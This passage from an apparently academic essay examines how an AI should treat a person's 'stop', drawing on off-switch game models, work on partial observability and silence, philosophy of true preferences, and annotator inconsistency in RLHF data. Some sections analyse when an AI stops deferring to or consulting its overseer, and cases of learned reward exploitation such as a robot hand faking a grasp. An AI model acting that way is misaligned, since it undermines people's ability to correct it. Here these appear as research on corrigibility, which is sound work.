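The bell curve and the Boltzmann formula are convenient, but neither is essential. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five numbers are enough to find the robot's best move, whatever its beliefs and whatever pattern the person's mistakes follow. They are the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the chances that she judges correctly in each case. Whenever acting at once is better than switching off, waiting is better still if

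chance of harm × average loss × chance that she stops it > chance of benefit × average gain × chance that she blocks it

In the worked case, this means that 6 times her rate of catching bad actions must exceed 7 times her rate of blocking good ones. The robot gains from consulting a nervous person who stops every bad action and 80% of good ones, since waiting for her is worth 1.4. It also gains from consulting a careless person who never blocks a good action but catches only 10% of bad ones, since waiting for her is worth 1.6. However, a "stop" from the nervous person is much weaker evidence than a "stop" from the careless one.

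To use the standard tools of game theory, Wängberg and colleagues treat a fallible person as someone who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this assumption artificial. It doesn't affect the calculation, because with only two options, picking the worse one by mistake has the same result as wanting it. More importantly, they also object that the robot in this model never learns anything about the person's preferences.

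In the signalling version, the person begins by making some choices, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these, then either cooks a new recipe, keeps to the old one or lets her decide. The main result still holds. If she sometimes errs, letting her decide can be best only if the robot is uncertain about her tastes. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best guess about her tastes never deferred to her, while robots that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes did. The paper compares the first robot to an ordinary neural network. The same problem could arise with reward models in RLHF if an AI treats the score as a fact about what someone wants.

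Some apparent mistakes happen because a person can't tell two options apart. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a threshold. If the difference in quality between two risottos is below the threshold, she can't say which is better. A robot that already knows her tastes then has no reason to consult her, but little is at stake because the two dishes are almost equally good.

More is at stake when a person's values conflict. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the AI, because she may choose differently on different days. Perhaps the owner wants both her keepsakes and an empty cupboard, and has never decided how much of one she would give up for the other. She might shout over one box in March and let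 a similar one go in April. An AI that took this for carelessness would estimate an error rate of 50%. In the worked case, waiting for her would then be worth 7 − 6.5 = 0.5, less than acting at once, so the AI would stop consulting her because she found the decision hard.

The proposed remedy is to let people answer that neither option is better, and to have the AI estimate several utility functions (numerical scores for how much a person values each option) instead of one. In a demonstration with two hidden utility functions, 100 choices were enough to recover the shape of both. The AI can then recognise a conflict between values instead of treating it as noise. Developers who train on comparisons could start by offering annotators a "can't compare" button, though some annotators would probably use it to avoid difficult questions.

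### Obedience without evidence

In all these models, the AI defers because the person's decision is informative, so an AI that thinks it knows better has no reason to defer. It is acceptable for the AI to overrule the toddler on that basis, but not the owner of the letters, who has a right to decide about her own property even when she decides badly.

Several proposals make obedience independent of the evidence. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon suggest giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no gain from finishing the task could outweigh obeying it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also builds obedience into what the AI maximises, and proves that a small set of built-in utilities is enough to guarantee it in a one-round game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. Its AI learns from rewards when to ask and when to act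 alone, and does not need to be unsure of the person's preferences.

If "stop" always took priority, an AI would have to obey a toddler's "stop" too, so the developer still has to decide whose "stop" counts. The rule also has no effect until somebody gives the order, and people can only object to what they notice.

### When the person cannot see what is happening

The person in the off-switch game knows exactly what the action is worth to her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code for the job is either legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code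 has these payoffs:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (her computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. This policy earns an average of 1 over the two versions.

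She and the assistant do better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She can then infer from the wait that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four outcomes are +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 1.75. Always waiting is no longer the best policy, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant's only goal is to get what she wants.

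Garber and colleagues prove that if either the person or the assistant knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make every decision without loss. In the original game, this is the person. When neither does, the person can benefit from knowing more even though the assistant then consults her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always wait if she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, it should run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

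If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, she can once again safely make every decision. But if it can tell her only part of what it knows, it can end up deferring to her less than if it could tell her nothing. Garber and colleagues assume a single round, a rational person and free feedback, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also caution that the payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about, so she should not necessarily want the policy with the highest payoff.

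Missing information can also make a person's permission misleading. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors have detected a damaged bracket, which the operator cannot see from the floor. The job is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She puts the chance of damage at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall.

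When she lets the robot proceed, we learn what she believed about the shelf, but very little about how much she minds a falling stack. Tong shows that the two can avoid the accident if they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a problem. She can then infer from the question that the shelf is damaged, and she stops the robot. When the robot is also unsure of her priorities, this policy is worth 96 points more on average than never asking.

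### Crediting feedback to what the person believed

An AI that knew what the person believed could make better use of her feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators thought it was holding the ball and approved. A system that takes their approval as a response to what the hand did learns to place the hand in front of the ball, while one that takes it as a response to what they thought they saw learns that they want the ball grasped.

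Lang and Forré describe each outcome by a list of features. To get a person's score for an outcome, they multiply how strongly she believes each feature is present by how much she likes it, then add up the results. In one example, a child, Alice, gives four stories scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4. The stories differ in how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction she finds in them. Solving the resulting four equations with four unknowns shows that she dislikes rule-breaking (−2) and moral lessons (−1) but likes non-linear storytelling (+2) and scariness (+1).

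The method fails for features that the person never notices. If someone reviews several pieces of code and overlooks the only security flaw, her scores are equally consistent with hating security flaws and loving them. A system could learn from those scores to add flaws. If she also scores one piece of code with a flaw that she notices, that score resolves the ambiguity, even if she still misses the first flaw.

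All this requires knowing what she believed. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent people's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea. In the letters example, an assistant that knew the owner had mistaken the box for her tax records would treat her shout as evidence about the tax records and leave its 20% estimate for the letters unchanged.

### Silence

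A person may be silent because she thinks nothing is happening. Silence therefore differs from permission in the off-switch game, where the robot tells the person what it proposes and she chooses to let it go ahead. In the letters example, the drop from 20% to about 0.6% after a silence is justified only if the owner was looking.

Suppose the assistant isn't sure whether she was. The right conclusion then depends on how likely it is that she was watching:

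| Chance that she was watching | Chance that she treasures the letters, given silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 0% | 20% |

A 10% chance that the owner was out of the room makes it six times as likely that she treasures her letters despite her silence. This matters most when the possible loss is large. Suppose losing treasured letters is worth −40 points instead of −4. If she is certainly watching, the assistant can expect to gain about 1 point by throwing the letters out after a silence, because she would almost certainly have shouted if she treasured them. If there is a 10% chance that she isn't watching, it can expect to lose 0.3 points.

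Repeated silence can be even more misleading. Suppose the assistant throws out ten boxes of letters and hears nothing. If it assumes that she was watching, it will be almost certain that she doesn't care about letters. But an owner with a reliability of 1 shouts 27% of the time even when she doesn't mind, so ten silences in a row are unlikely if she is watching. If the assistant had allowed a 10% chance that she was away the whole time, it should now put that chance at 76%, and the chance that she treasures her letters at 15%.

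The users in the ten million homes are present but can't see the pattern, so the developer should barely change its estimate of what they value, even if none of them objects. To learn anything from a user's reaction, the assistant would first have to tell her what it was doing, for example that it had suggested staying in on six evenings that month, and wait for her answer.

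## What makes a value a person's true value

Suppose the assistant puts the box down and asks, and the next morning the owner says she was being sentimental and the letters can go. In the models so far, the letters have one fixed worth to her, and her shout and her answer are both more or less reliable signs of it. This leaves open what would make one judgement, rather than the other, a sign of what she really values. To settle that, the assistant's developer needs an account of what makes a value hers, and economists and philosophers have proposed several that disagree.

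### When people contradict their own refusals

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and promise to tighten the ropes if he asks them to let him go. When he hears the song, he signals them to untie him, and they tie him tighter.

A person's refusal can also conflict with their later judgement. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas left Dax Cowart blind and severely burned. For months he begged his doctors to stop treating him, but they carried on, with antiseptic baths that he found agonising. He later became a lawyer, married and said he was happy to be alive, but he maintained for the rest of his life that the doctors should have let him refuse treatment.

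Childbirth is one of the few settings where a researcher has tracked a conflict between people's earlier and later preferences from beginning to end. In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked pregnant women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia. He asked them roughly a month before the birth, at several stages of labour, and roughly a month afterwards. Before labour and in its early stage, the women preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour they preferred to avoid pain, but a month after the birth they had returned to their original preference.

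Dementia can separate the two judgements by years. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed thoroughly happy. He imagined that before her illness she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease. If she then got pneumonia, her doctors would have to choose between following the document and treating a woman who seemed content. In a 2016 Dutch case, a woman with dementia had earlier asked in writing for euthanasia. When her doctor began the procedure, she tried to get up, and her relatives held her while the doctor finished. The Dutch courts acquitted the doctor.

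### Preference as nothing more than choice

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economics could do without reference to what goes on in a consumer's mind. If a shopper buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same money, she has revealed a preference for tea. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that earlier theories started from a preference for something, such as pleasure, and used it to explain choice. Revealed preference theory starts from the choices and treats a "preference" as only a formal summary of them. This approach appeals to AI developers because choices are observable. It also protects people from anyone who claims to know their wishes better than they do.

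If nothing lies behind a choice, though, a choice can't be mistaken. Ulysses preferred to be tied up before he heard the Sirens and preferred to be freed once he heard them, and his crew would have no reason to favour one preference over the other. The same problem arises with ordinary temptations. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same hour. Treating "a Mars bar chosen at four o'clock" and "a Mars bar chosen at two" as different goods would make these choices consistent, but then no choice would be evidence about any other, and past choices couldn't be used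 to predict what someone would want an assistant to do next.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he attacked the assumption that people always choose what is best for themselves. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes a passage in which he says that a choice may be a compromise, with the person's own welfare as only one consideration. People also act on commitments. Perhaps the owner would be happier with an empty cupboard but promised her sister that she would keep the letters. An assistant that took her shout as evidence of what makes her happy would then be wrong.

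This is a weaker objection to using refusals as evidence of values, because she may care about keeping promises across situations. Habit is a stronger objection. If she has stopped every box from leaving the house for thirty years without wondering what was in it, her shout comes from routine, and she may not care about letters at all.

### What a better-informed self would want

A natural fix is to count only the preferences a person would keep with better information and better thinking. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing whether a desire persists after the person has vividly and repeatedly brought the relevant facts to mind. The philosopher Peter Railton asked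 what a fully informed version of someone would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. If he knew what was wrong, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

Railton's refinement matters because a fully informed version of a person may not want for herself what the actual person needs. For example, she would not want a guidebook, but she would want her uninformed self to carry one.

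On this account, the crew were right to tie Ulysses tighter, because he gave his order knowing what the song would do to him and could not think clearly when he tried to cancel it. A shout from an owner who mistook the letters for tax records also carries less weight.

Labour is a harder case because each of the three judgements is limited in some way. A month before giving birth for the first time, a woman doesn't know how labour will feel. During active labour she knows how it feels but is in no state to weigh it against anything else. A month after the birth she can think calmly, but she has to rely on her memory of the pain.

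Medical facts can also overturn the calm judgement. Sutton, Detering and colleagues (2023), in *Women's expectations about birth, requests for pain relief in labor*, followed 15 women in Melbourne expecting their first babies who hoped to avoid pain-relieving drugs. Classes, books and websites often encourage women to avoid these drugs to prevent complications. But a research review that Sutton and colleagues cite, covering studies since 2005, found no more caesareans or forceps births among women who had epidurals, though their labours lasted about half an hour longer. A woman who planned to refuse an epidural because she feared surgery was misinformed. Full information might support what she asked for in labour over what she wrote in her birth plan.

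A deeper problem is that there may be no single fully informed version of a person to consult. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that some facts about a life can be known only by living it, and that living it changes the person who is supposed to judge. Someone who had lived both a religious life and a worldly one might favour whichever came second, or end up with a character that neither would have produced alone. Margo's case is more extreme. To make a fully informed comparison between her present life and death, she would need to know what it is like to live with dementia, and also have the ability to make such comparisons, which dementia has taken from her.

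Infante and colleagues make a related objection to economists who try to "purify" preferences by removing the effects of error. They imagine Joe, who picks whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter, cake or fruit, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how cake affects pleasure and fruit affects health, but he may still find that nothing settles how much pleasure is worth how much health. If so, he has no ranking of cake and fruit by which Joe's choices could be mistaken. Infante and colleagues conclude that these economists implicitly assume an "inner rational agent", a perfect reasoner with complete preferences inside a faulty mind, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

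*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a philosophical reply, argues that purification doesn't need any such creature. Joe's purified preferences could be the ones he would have if his beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together and he were otherwise changed as little as possible. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and chooses cake, the smallest change that makes him coherent may be to have him choose fruit. This works well for plain inconsistencies, but less well when two repairs are equally small, since Joe could also become coherent by giving up his intention to stay healthy. The reply concedes that several coherent versions of a person may be equally close to the real one.

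A person's aims can also be informed and coherent but still bad. Gabriel notes that someone can be fully informed and reason flawlessly towards harming herself or other people.

### Values endorsed on reflection

Harry Frankfurt's work of the early 1970s suggests another standard, the person's own verdict on her desires. In Frankfurt's best-known example, an addict wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that want, and the second desire shows that he sides against the first. On accounts of this kind, a person's true values are those she endorses when she reflects on what should guide her. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) places such higher-order preferences among people's longer-term commitments, as one of several layers that also include momentary wants, practical goals and abstract values.

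This helps explain the difference between Ulysses and a sailor whose crew tied him up without being asked. Both would strain at the ropes, but only Ulysses had decided in advance which of his desires should prevail.

It also suggests a reading of Christensen-Szalanski's results. The discount functions in his title describe how much less a benefit counts the further off it is, and a function that falls steeply at first can reverse a preference as an event approaches. Suppose that pain relief is worth 6 points on the day of labour and the satisfaction of a birth without anaesthesia 10 points the day after, and that a woman divides each by one plus the number of days until she gets it. Thirty days ahead, relief is worth 6/31, or 0.19, and satisfaction 10/32, or 0.31. On the day itself, relief is worth 6 and satisfaction 5, so her preference has reversed although only the distance to the two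 outcomes has changed. If this is what happened, the preference for pain relief was a temporary distortion, and the judgements before and after it are better evidence of what the women truly valued.

Sutton and colleagues' interviews suggest that this conclusion is premature. All 15 women asked for some kind of pain-relieving drug once they were in labour. Fourteen had said beforehand that they would use nitrous oxide if gentler methods failed, so this was only partly a reversal, though ten had clearly wanted to avoid an epidural. By the paper's count, six of the nine women whose requests staff postponed or never met reported trauma afterwards, compared with one of the six who got relief at once. The sample is tiny, and if delay had no effect on trauma, a gap at least this large in this direction would still occur by chance about one time in twelve. Several of the nine also had forceps deliveries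 or other interventions they had not expected. Still, the interviews do not suggest that women were generally grateful to staff who held out for the original plan.

The plan also didn't always come from calm personal reflection. One woman, Yvonne, described the wish for a natural birth as "an expectation, a pressure", and several felt afterwards that they had failed. Even on calm reflection, people can endorse wants they have lowered to fit their circumstances. A midwife who treats the birth plan as the woman's true value and her request as noise may be siding with other people's expectations against her.

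Cowart was later glad to be alive, which suggests that when he refused treatment, he underestimated the life he could have. But he also valued control over what others did to his body, and he still endorsed that value after he knew how things had turned out. A developer who checked refusals by asking people later whether they were pleased with the result would learn that Cowart was glad to be alive, but not that he still valued that control.

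The hardest case for this account is a person who can no longer reflect. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether a life has gone well by the person's own standards. Margo, who has dementia, can still enjoy a peanut-butter sandwich but can't form a view of her life as a whole. Dworkin argued that her last competent view therefore stands, and that doctors should follow the document in which she recorded it. The bioethicist Rebecca Dresser replied that people who write such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them, and that competent patients often change their minds as an illness develops, which Margo no longer has the chance to do. Dresser also held that doctors owe their concern to the patient who exists now and her present interests.

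Dworkin's argument seems strongest for a patient who is indifferent to treatment. It is much weaker in the Dutch case, where the woman resisted. She may not have understood what she was resisting, so her movement was poor evidence of her view of her life. But a person with dementia can still be frightened or hurt, and her present reaction is better evidence of her interest in avoiding that than anything she wrote years before.

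### Preferences made in the asking

All the accounts so far assume that a person already has values for a refusal to reveal. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators gave reasons to doubt this. In experiments from the 1970s, many people who chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely larger win still put a higher price on the second bet. Kanwal and Tran review related findings. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the two figures carry the same information. On this view, people often form a preference only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

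In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who already had a coffee mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12, while those who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, so only the framing differed. It seems irrational for the framing to double the value, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to assume that a correct figure exists.

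The owner's shout is like a selling price because she is reacting to the loss of the letters, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. If the assistant had found the same box in a neighbour's skip and offered it to her, she might have declined it. If no true value lies between those two reactions, the assistant can't be wrong about how much she values the letters, although it can still be wrong about how she will react.

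The experiments support the claim that people form many of their preferences when asked about them, but not that they form all of them this way. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, as when a household picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity. The experiments also used mugs, snacks and gambles, about which people have little reason to hold firm views. Someone who has kept the same box of letters through four house moves has shown a lasting preference that no single question created.

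The ten million homes pose a worse problem for the view that preferences are constructed. If nobody has settled preferences about how often to see friends, then an assistant that talks people into staying at home has not frustrated any true preference. It has only helped to form one, as friends and advertisers do. Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and conclude that developers should govern this influence. They would check whether the person endorses the change on reflection, whether her beliefs are still well grounded, and whether anyone has manipulated her. The list is reasonable, but its first item brings back the reflective standard. Someone who holds this view still has to tell good construction from bad, and seems to need the person's considered judgement to do so.

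### The case against preferences as values

AI developers have mostly worked as if this dispute were settled. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual approach of fitting a reward function to people's preferences "preferentist".

They mainly object that a preference is too thin to serve as a value, because a ranking contains no reasons. Philosophers call values such as honesty, health and helpfulness thick concepts, because they describe and evaluate at once. Judging whether an action was helpful requires knowing what somebody was trying to do and whether the action got her closer to it. Rankings don't include this information, so a system that learns only the rankings has little basis for judging a new kind of case. Rewards that are added up moment by moment also don't fit well with values that stretch over time. For example, whether the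 owner keeps a promise by saving the letters today depends on what she told her sister last year.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options separately under each concept that matters to her, weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then acts. The owner, for example, may judge that keeping the letters is more loyal but throwing them away is tidier. If she can't compare loyalty with tidiness, the second step may produce no ranking. In this model, people construct their preferences, as Slovic held, but they do so from values and reasons that an AI could learn about.

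They also favour models in which people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An AI with such a model would give more weight to decisions that followed longer thought. The owner's answer the next morning would usually count for more than what she shouted with one second to think. Cowart's refusals would count for a great deal, because he repeated them for months.

Smart and colleagues extended the criticism in 2026. Of the 94 papers they reviewed, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, 87% maximised some measure of utility, and 53% treated values as static. The 82% and 87% figures are fairly solid, since pairs of readers agreed about 85% of the time on those questions. The 53% figure is much less reliable, because they agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as static. Researchers can use rankings as data without believing that values consist only of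 rankings. But most of the papers don't describe what values are, so a reader cannot check whether the data are good evidence of them.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, connects the problem to the old finding that people's behavior often does not match their stated attitudes. People may lack the means to do what they value, may be trading it against something else, or may be unsure. In two experiments Li cites, about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

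The right alternative is less clear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on the standards. A good assistant stops when its employer says so, but that standard doesn't determine what it should do with the next box.

Defenders of feedback can reasonably reply that every alternative still depends on some human response. People can agree on standards for an assistant only by saying or doing something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that language models can supply the meaning of words like "helpful", but the models learned those meanings from what people wrote. Finding the nearest coherent version of Joe requires first finding out what the actual Joe believes and intends. Hegemann and colleagues, who insist that preferences and values are not interchangeable, accept that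 values can be observed only when people express them in particular situations, and that preference judgements can be evidence of values.

The critics can accept this reply and still ask for different evidence. A developer who has only the owner's shout could collect fifty more comparisons between boxes, or could ask her why this one matters. Her answer ("they're from my husband") would give a reason that the comparisons might never reveal. But she may make up a reason on the spot, so the assistant should check it against what she does later.

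### How much a stop counts on each account

If preference is nothing more than choice, a stop proves that the owner preferred halting to carrying on, but only at that moment. Her answer the next morning proves just as conclusively what she prefers then, so neither is evidence that the other was mistaken.

On the informed-preference account, a person's order to stop is strong evidence of what she values, but other facts can defeat it. Ulysses' crew had an unusually good reason to discount his order to untie him, because he had told them beforehand, with full knowledge, to disobey it. Few people leave such instructions. Without them, anyone who wants to discount an order to stop should be able to name the fact the person lacks or what is clouding her judgement. As Cowart's case shows, predicting that she will be grateful later is not enough.

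If a person's true values are those they endorse on reflection, saying "stop" is one input to that reflection, and its weight depends on the conditions in which they say it. Suppose a patient agreed beforehand to a painful treatment, which makes it 80% likely that continuing fits his considered values. Suppose also that the pain alone would make half of the patients whose values favour continuing cry "stop", and that 95% of the other patients would cry "stop". After one cry, the chance that continuing fits his values is still 68%. Now the staff pause, relieve the pain and ask again. If only 10% of the first group would still refuse, compared with 95% of the second, a repeated refusal cuts the chance to 18%. The second "stop" is much stronger evidence than the first, and the staff could get it only by obeying the first.

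If people construct their preferences, then telling the assistant to stop helps shape what she wants, and so does the assistant's next question. "Do you really need all this old paper?" and "Shall I put your husband's letters back?" may get opposite answers, and no fact about her would show which is right. The assistant could ask in more than one way and treat the matter as unsettled if the answers differ.

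All of this favours putting the box of letters down, since she can still throw them out tomorrow. But a pause can sometimes do harm. Untying Ulysses for a few minutes would have drowned him, and stopping Cowart's treatment would probably have killed him before he could reconsider.

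## Whether rejecting a harm is better evidence than other feedback

The assistant's developer may have the owner's ratings, choices between answers and written instructions as well as her shout. The case for trusting the shout over the others rests on four claims. The harm is concrete, so she does not have to imagine it, and it is present, so she can see it. She is the one who will suffer it, so she has reason to judge carefully. And people agree more about what is bad than about what is best, so her refusal should indicate what other people would refuse.

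### Concrete choices and written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared how well people's choices and their written instructions predict what they choose next. They asked 267 adults in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants had at least a minute to write, could look back at their choices, and stood to earn more if the agent chose well. They then made 13 new choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these from a participant's earlier choices, and another from the participant's instructions.

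| What the AI had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Choices beat instructions by only three points, but the AI was already right 65% of the time with no information, so choices added nine points and instructions six. Two choices on suitable questions were enough to match the instructions. People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words, since instructions that an AI wrote from the same choices did about as well as the choices. The AI's instructions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239 for those people wrote.

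Choices were the better guide for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Participants could hardly tell which was better for them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of people picked the more accurate one to act for them, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A developer therefore can't rely on users to say which kind of feedback is the better guide.

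This supports the claim about concreteness, but any concrete choice has the same advantage, including an annotator's choice between two answers. Nobody in the experiment refused a harm, and the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Refusals are more distinctively useful when instructions leave something out. In an example from Ellis and Huang, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. She hadn't thought to rule out long layovers, but she would reject this flight as soon as she saw it.

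### Answers from people with no opinion

Another advantage of refusals, which the four claims leave out, is that nobody has to ask for them. An annotator has to give a rating even if she has no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when researchers asked the same people the same political questions at different times, the answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

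Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF often mistakes non-attitudes and other unstable answers for preferences. They sort annotators' answers into four kinds, with examples from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbots' replies. In each example, one annotator scored the same exchange more than once.

| Kind of answer | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
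| Constructed preference | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scores 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret answers cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeats the user's words scores 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scores 63 and 85 | Train on it |

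To tell these apart, a developer can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or ask about related cases. A genuine preference should mostly stay the same. These checks can't detect people who understand the question differently but consistently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

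Ghafouri and colleagues counted an annotator as inconsistent when she scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 20% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. The typical PRISM annotator, however, was inconsistent on 56% of her similar pairs. Both PRISM figures can be right only if annotators who rated many similar pairs were much more consistent, so the overall figure of 20% is probably more reliable.

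In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistencies involved exactly the same exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. The non-attitudes are therefore 57% of cases that had already failed a test of consistency, not 57% of all annotations.

PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that had the same meaning in different words, and 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of it.

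Annotators who contradicted themselves more also gave lower harm ratings, by 13.2 points on average, so a bigger sample won't cancel out these errors the way it largely would if they were random. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. Counting every annotator equally will therefore produce a more permissive system than keeping only the consistent ones.

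The consistent annotators are not necessarily right. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates everything above 85 can't differ by 15 points from her own earlier rating, even if she gives her ratings little thought. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering annotators produces better reward models.

The inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and were steady on clear-cut items, which is evidence against the suggestion that they were simply not paying attention. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation, so a developer can't solve the problem by recruiting a different sort of person. Even a more elaborate statistical model that allowed for some annotators being noisier than others couldn't recover preferences that people never had.

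All these ratings came from people asked to judge descriptions of harms that would mostly fall on others. An owner with no opinion about the letters would probably say nothing as the box went by, so non-attitudes should be rarer among spontaneous refusals. Constructed preferences may be just as common in refusals as in ratings, because the owner's reaction still depends on how the event looks to her at that moment.

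### What being present adds

When an AI asks permission at every step, the person, like an annotator, has to answer whether or not she has thought about the question. By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks before it runs commands or changes files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and that constant asking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

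We can't infer from the 93% acceptance rate how many requests people considered. A user who reads every request from the agent and objects to 7% of them will accept 93%. A user who would object to 10% but reads only seven requests in ten, and approves the rest unread, will also accept 93%, but she would have refused about 3% of the requests she approved if she had read them. Both users' refusals are good evidence, but the second user's approvals are less reliable.

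The display also affects what a person sees. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether they could change the preferences people express without changing people's goals. They taught participants the scoring rules of a simple driving game, in which a vehicle loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then watched pairs of short clips and said which clip in each pair was better.

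Two sensible ways to judge a clip are to count the points earned in it and to measure how far the driving fell short of the best possible. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination and each clip lasts three moves. In clip A it drives the wrong way but collects two coins, for a score of −1. In clip B it drives straight towards the destination and scores −3. Clip A has more points, but it leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the destination, so the best possible final score is 36, compared with 40 after clip B.

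Participants' choices followed each clip's points more closely when the screen displayed them, and the shortfall from the best driving when it displayed that instead, although nobody had told them to use either number. Training people to judge in one of these ways had a similar effect, and rewording the question had a smaller, less consistent one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present these methods as ways to improve data, because a learning algorithm does better when people's answers fit its assumptions. In several of their tests, the algorithm recovered the game's true scoring more reliably.

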